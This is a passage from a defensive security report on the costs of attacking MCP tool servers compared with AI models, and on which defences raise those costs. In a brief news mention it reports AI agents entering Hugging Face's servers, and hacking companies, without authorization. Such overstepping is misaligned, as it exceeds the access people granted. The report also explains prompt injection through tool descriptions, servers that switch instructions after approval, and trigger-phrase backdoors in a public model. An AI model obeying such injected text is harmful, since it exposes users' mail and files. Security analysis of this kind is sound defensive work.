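The attacker can choose among thousands of publishers but only a few leading laboratories. Suppose a deceptive email fools 1% of the maintainers who receive it. An attacker who sends it to 100 of them will probably fool at least one:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

This assumes that each maintainer has the same, independent chance of being fooled. A thief who only wants passwords can target any maintainer with enough users, but someone who wants the weights of one particular model has to get past one particular company, which can spend heavily on guarding them. RAND similarly notes that its ratings estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the chance of at least one success is higher when many attackers try.

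An MCP server also holds its users' credentials, such as the keys to their mailboxes. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a very valuable file but no access to those users' email, and needs hardware to run the model.

Hostile code works equally well whichever model the user has chosen, while text that manipulates one model may fail on another, or on the next version of the same one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with a version between them whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 1 September. An attacker who relied on hidden instructions might have had to rewrite them twice in those five months. The MIOU servers would have needed no changes, and their developers had no safety training to defeat.

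### Where the comparison breaks down

Tool servers and AI models suit different attackers. A thief who wants cryptocurrency has little use for a model's weights, and a government that wants a rival's best model won't find it on a user's computer. Comparing the cost of the two attacks is useful mainly to someone who wants to steal from an AI user or act in that user's name, because that person can choose to attack either the server or the model.

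For that attacker, the closest alternative is prompt injection, which takes even less preparation than a fake server and doesn't require anyone to install anything. Against a weaker model with access to the user's files, a hostile web page could well be the easier attack. The fake server works better against the best models, which now resist most published injections, and against users who would notice strange behaviour in a conversation but would not read a package's code.

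The cost gap also depends on which servers and models are compared. Most of the evidence for cheap attacks comes from obscure servers with a single maintainer, while the models that are expensive to attack are the most valuable in the world. A large company's official MCP server may be much harder to take over than a volunteer's project, though it still depends on packages that outsiders maintain.

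Many models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. RAND points out that there is no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. An attacker can also alter such a model and publish the result. Souly and colleagues altered one in a laboratory, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Whether the attack worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the harmless training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The altered model scored about the same on ordinary tests. Someone could upload a model like this under a plausible name, much as attackers do with MCP servers.

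The sites that host these models are targets too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* mentions that two of OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. Hugging Face is the best-known public site for open-weight models. Publishing a backdoored model there would probably be about as easy as publishing a hostile server. The model would be less useful for stealing keys, because it could do nothing until a host gave it tools and the trigger appeared, whereas a server's code runs at once. Much of the difference in difficulty therefore comes from whether the attacker is targeting a public site, where anyone can upload, or a guarded company. Servers seem easier to attack partly because nearly all of them come from public sites.

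Attacks on shared software can also give intruders access to a restricted model. In 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, with the help of information from a data breach. Tom's Hardware traces that information to a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers, and traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, the library whose malicious release also reached FutureSearch through an MCP server. The intruders could use the model, which is much less than having its weights, but they gained that access because of a compromised open-source package, not an attack on Anthropic's own defences.

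## Which defences raise the attacker's costs

In the worked example of a fake server, the attacker needed about 60 installs to break even. A defence is useful if it makes breaking even harder, either by reducing installs or by reducing what the attacker gains from each one. An attack goes through the registry's checks first and the host's last.

### Checks at the registry

The name check in the official MCP registry stops a stranger from updating Alice's entry or listing her npm package as his own. He can still open a GitHub account with a similar name and list a copy of her server under that name. The developer of the fake postmark-mcp could have passed the check by listing the npm package under a personal account.

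Verification is more useful when the genuine publisher is a company. Postmark, for example, can claim a registry name based on its own web domain, and a user who knows the domain can then tell its server from a copy. But an attacker can buy a lookalike domain for a few dollars a year, so verification adds little to the attacker's costs and protects only people who read the name carefully.

Review by the registry's maintainers does little to hinder attackers. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive". The Model Context Protocol documentation mentions plans to consider stricter rate limits and AI-based spam detection. These would hinder a mass operation, like the hundreds of fakes Island found, much more than an attacker who spends a month on one convincing copy.

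A short list of servers is easier to check than a long one. Claude's connectors directory held more than 950 servers in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of the number in the official registry a month later. Developers have to submit their servers to the directory, but the announcement doesn't describe the review.

### Scanning before installation

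Scanners can read a server's tool descriptions, read its code, or run it and watch what it does. mcp-scan, which reads only the descriptions, caught 4 of 120 hostile servers in the test by Zhao and colleagues. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared the other two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code found problems in both of the Python servers and in none of the seven JavaScript ones, which the tool could not analyse properly. Running each server in a sandbox found problems in all nine.

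The test covered only nine servers, and a better code reader would narrow the gap. A scanner that runs a server can also miss an attack that starts after the scan ends, a weakness that these nine servers could not reveal. The productivity-suite server turned hostile only after the host had called its tools three times, and SANDWORM_MODE waited at least 48 hours before adding its server.

Smithery was early to scan its whole registry. Dhanave (2025), in *Registry-level MCP security*, reports that from April 2025 Smithery ran mcp-scan on every listed server and showed the result on the server's page before a user could connect. Because mcp-scan looks for hostile text, it gave users little protection against hostile code.

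### What it would cost to scan the official registry

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server in 2025. For the 21,643 servers in the official registry, that comes to:

21,643 × $0.50 = $10,821.50

21,643 × 10 minutes = 216,430 minutes, or about 3,600 machine-hours

Scanning all 72,606 version records would cost about $36,300 and take about 12,100 machine-hours. After that, the registry would only need to scan new versions. It added an average of about 6,600 a month in its first eleven months, and scanning that many would cost about $3,300 a month.

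Searching honest servers for weaknesses takes somewhat longer. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws and confirms them by trying to exploit them. On 500 randomly chosen servers it averaged about 15 minutes each, which comes to roughly 5,600 machine-hours for the whole registry. Most of that time went on steps that used a language model.

AI has become much cheaper since Zhao and colleagues ran their test with GPT-4o. If the price of the same work has fallen tenfold, one pass over the registry would now cost about $1,100.

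People's time would cost more. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. Suppose a registry's scanner raised false alarms at the same rate, and a person needed half an hour to clear each one:

21,643 × 7.2% = 1,558 servers

1,558 × 0.5 hours = 779 hours

That is almost 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. The largest AI companies depend on MCP and could easily pay for it, so cost alone does not explain why nobody scans the whole registry.

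Socket reported in 2025 that the maintainers had deliberately left scanning out of the first version, and they have since prioritised other work. In March 2026 they listed deeper security work among the areas they would support if volunteers organised it but would not start themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's August roadmap makes security one of five priorities, but that work covers logins and agent identity, not the vetting of servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

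A "scanned" label could also mislead people. AI-Infra-Guard missed 6 of 10 poisoned tool descriptions, and an attacker can rerun the scanner, at fifty cents a scan, until a hostile server passes. Padilla warns that findings about a remote server may be out of date by the time anyone reads them.

Scanning is still worth doing because it would catch careless attackers, and the MIOU and Oura campaigns show that many attackers reuse the same malware. It would make mass publishing less profitable but do little against a patient attacker.

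### Approved lists and private registries

Bob's employer can decide which servers he may install. Errico and colleagues recommend keeping a private registry of only vetted servers and blocking direct installation from npm, PyPI and public MCP lists. Staff would review each server's code and dependencies, scan it for malware and pin its version. They would do the same for every update.

If Bob's coding agent guesses the package name mcp-server-git, the request goes to the company's registry, which has no such package, and the installation fails. The hijacked release of dforge-mcp was the latest version for only 35 minutes, so it would probably have been gone before anyone finished reviewing it. A reviewer would have caught postmark-mcp copying emails only if they had noticed one added line.

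An approved list can't control a remote server, because the server's operator can change the code after the review. It also fails if employees use servers that aren't on it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes these "shadow" servers in the beta version of its list of the ten main MCP risks. Shadow software seems to be common. TechInformed cites a survey in which 82% of companies found AI agents they had not known about, though Token Security, which paid for the survey, has an interest in the problem.

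*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in other countries, warns that every tool and outside data source gives attackers another way in. The agencies advise organisations to use trusted registries, lists of permitted tools and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of every component in a program. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also advise giving agents only the access a task needs. The NSA analysts advise organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers.

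The July revision of MCP makes lists easier to enforce for remote servers. Each request must now include the operation and the tool's name in its headers, which are labels outside the body of the message. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), this lets a gateway, a checkpoint for a company's traffic, act on a request without reading the body. A gateway could let Bob's assistant read calendar entries but block it from deleting them. It would not detect a server that does something else under a permitted tool name.

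Anthropic says administrators can also connect a server for a whole organisation in one step. This saves work, but one bad approval then affects everyone in the organisation.

### Frozen installs

Corelight's two-week test suggests that a frozen install blocks attacks through new releases and dependencies. OWASP's entry on supply-chain attacks, *MCP04:2025*, recommends pinning package versions, keeping internal copies of packages and checking signatures at both installation and start-up. It also lists warning signs for security staff, such as a changed hash, a new dependency or a connection to an unknown domain.

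Keeping the frozen version up to date takes work, which a catalogue can do once for many users. Docker checks every night whether the servers in its catalogue have newer code to review. Stacklok, whose free ToolHive software runs MCP servers in containers, says that strict version pinning kept its users from downloading the malicious packages of September 2025. It also rebuilt its own server images after npm had removed those packages.

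Freezing mainly protects users of genuine servers that attackers hijack later, and those servers can have far more users than a fake. It doesn't protect users from a server that was already hostile when they chose it, as most of the malicious servers in OX's study seem to have been.

### Containers and network limits

A container runs a program with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Errico and colleagues recommend containers that can write only to named folders, connect only to listed addresses and cannot read the user's stored credentials. When Errico and colleagues wrote, hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor did not isolate servers by default.

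If Bob had run one of the MIOU servers this way, its hidden task would still have started, but its request for the encrypted file would have been blocked because the address was not on the list. Even if the file had arrived, the malware would have found no browser passwords or wallets in the container. In the same setup, the LiteLLM malware would have found only the keys the server needed.

Isolation therefore reduces what the attacker earns from each victim. In the example with 60 installs, if half of the users isolated their servers and the attacker earned nothing from them, the attacker would need 120 installs to break even.

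An attacker can abuse whatever access a server needs to do its job. The postmark-mcp server needed a key to the mail account and a connection to Postmark, and it sent its hidden copies through Postmark. A container that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have let every copy through, because Postmark had to be on the list. A file server has a similar problem, since it must read the files it manages.

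Isolation also doesn't control what passes between servers through the model. Even if Alice's weather server can connect only to a weather service, a forecast containing malicious instructions could cause Bob's assistant to send files through his mail server.

Stacklok calls containers with network limits an effective defence against the September 2025 attack, but it sells the approach and published no measurements. The NSA analysts, who don't sell a product, also recommend isolation, along with a proxy that allows outgoing connections only to specified addresses. For private data, they prefer a local copy of a server because it reduces leaks, but this makes sense only if the local copy is isolated.

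### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A stolen token is less useful to an attacker if it grants little access or expires soon. Errico and colleagues report that GitHub's official MCP server offered more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files. If Bob only wants his assistant to read the code in one repository, he can give the server a token that allows only that. An attacker who takes over the server then gets read access to that repository instead of access to his whole account.

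Companies often give all employees the same token. If one computer is infected, the company has to replace the token on every machine, and its logs can't show whose copy the thief used. Separate logins for each person avoid both problems. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a stricter proposal, in which administrators control a registry of tools and an agent receives a limited credential only when it needs one.

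Credential expiry helps most against thieves who collect passwords in bulk and sell them later. It helps much less against automated theft, because an attacker can use a one-hour token within seconds. It also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed only the access its users had meant to give it.

Login rules changed most in the July revision. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a host must now use the credentials that identify it only with the login server that issued them, and must register again if that server changes. If a login server's reply includes the server's name, the host must check that name before exchanging the one-time code for a token. These rules make it harder for a hostile server to trick a host into sending a code or credential to the wrong place.

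The revision also deprecates the automatic registration behind the callback flaw that Zhou and colleagues found on most of the servers they tested. Instead, a host identifies itself by the address of a document describing it. Servers may keep automatic registration for compatibility, and deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so attackers will probably still find servers that use the old method well into 2027.

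The maintainers also want to finish work on proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret key that stays with the token's rightful holder. Someone who copied only the token could not use it. This would limit the damage from a leak like the one Smithery's flaw made possible, but it would not help against a local server that also has the key.

Other parts of the revision put convenience first. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that when an agent needs more access during a task, its host should keep the permissions it has already requested. The host can also obtain refresh tokens, which let it get new access tokens without another login. Long tasks need both, but they let an agent's access grow over time and outlast any single short-lived token.

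### Approval prompts and change alerts

Approving each tool call does not stop code that runs at launch, because that code runs before the first approval prompt appears. Bob's approval of the server itself is the decision that matters for that code.

That decision can also go out of date. Errico and colleagues found that almost all hosts automatically turned on new tools that a server added. They recommend that a host block a new tool, tell the user that the agent tried to use it and wait for approval. Kraishan recommends a similar approval step when a server's address changes.

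The July revision makes two copies of a server's tool list easier to compare, because the list should no longer differ between connections and should arrive in a consistent order. But a host receives notices of changes only if it asks for them, and they come from the server, which also suggests how long the host may reuse its saved copy. A hostile server could send no notice, so the host has to fetch the list and compare it itself.

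The NSA analysts describe a demonstration in which a hostile server gave a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new instruction led the host to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A host that kept the approved text and compared it with the current text before each use would have detected the switch.

Too many alerts would train people to click "yes". Few servers in Kraishan's census had moved to a different host, so alerts for changed addresses would probably be rare enough to deserve attention. Tool descriptions probably change more often, and host applications would need to distinguish small corrections from new instructions or abilities.

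An alert also can't reveal new code behind an unchanged description, such as the line in postmark-mcp. Cyber Compliance Watch reports that OWASP's February 2026 guide for server developers calls for cryptographically signed tool descriptions. Signatures would reveal tampering by an outsider, but a hijacker who can publish as Alice could probably sign as Alice too, as happened with provenance attestations.

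### Who does the work and who pays

Most of these measures cost somebody other than the person they protect.

| Defence | Who does the work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | Registry maintainers and publishers | Small, since software does most of it |
| Scanning | Registries and marketplaces | About $10,800 for one pass at 2025 prices, plus staff time for false alarms |
| Approved lists | The user's employer | Staff to review each server and update, and slower access for employees |
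| Frozen installs | The user, or a catalogue | Late security fixes, or the work of reviewing updates |
| Containers and network limits | The user, the employer or the host's developer | Setting permissions for each server |
| Narrow credentials | The connected service and the user | More logins, and tasks that fail for lack of access |
| Change alerts | The host's developer | Development work, and more questions for users |

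A large company can do all of this, but a home user like Bob has to rely on the defaults. The host's developer can best help him, because one change to the defaults protects every user. Isolating local servers by default would probably protect the most people, since it would limit what hostile code could do whether it came from a fake server, a hijacked one or a poisoned dependency.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, reached a similar conclusion about hosts. They sorted 49 attacks by which part of the system could stop each one earliest, and which could limit the damage if that failed. For a rug pull, the registry is the first defence, but it can check only what a publisher submits, so the host has to catch what the server does later. None of the 13 defence products they compared with this list covered more than 38% of the attacks that hosts should stop.

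The percentages count attacks that a product could address in principle, and the researchers did not test whether it detects them. Some percentages also conflict, with one table listing ToolHive as covering all registry and supply-chain attacks and another listing it as covering none. The study is more useful for deciding who should act than for choosing a product.

### Ordinary software or something new

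Some security specialists see MCP servers as ordinary software. Stacklok advises users to apply the same discipline as with any other code they run on their machines. The recorded attacks support this view. postmark-mcp, GHAPPIER, MIOU and the LiteLLM malware all relied on hostile code, and the measures that hinder them, such as fixed versions and containers, are older than MCP. The NSA analysts say companies can follow most of their recommendations with standard tools.

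Others argue that MCP needs controls of its own. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 kinds of threat and points out that a model chooses tools by reading free text that the protocol does not check. An attacker can therefore change what an agent does without changing any code. The paper also notes that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has no suitable category for this, and that tools for preventing data leaks often don't inspect MCP messages. The NSA analysts agree that established defences don't adequately cover these risks, but warn that proxies designed for MCP are still immature.

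Ordinary controls should come first, because nearly all recorded thefts used code and the best models now resist most published text attacks. But these controls examine one server at a time. Bob's employer can review, freeze and isolate the weather server and the mail server separately, and neither review would show that text from one could influence how the model uses the other. The host is the only program that handles both, so it could, for example, ask Bob again before sending an email in any conversation that has included text from an outside server, and show him every recipient and attachment.
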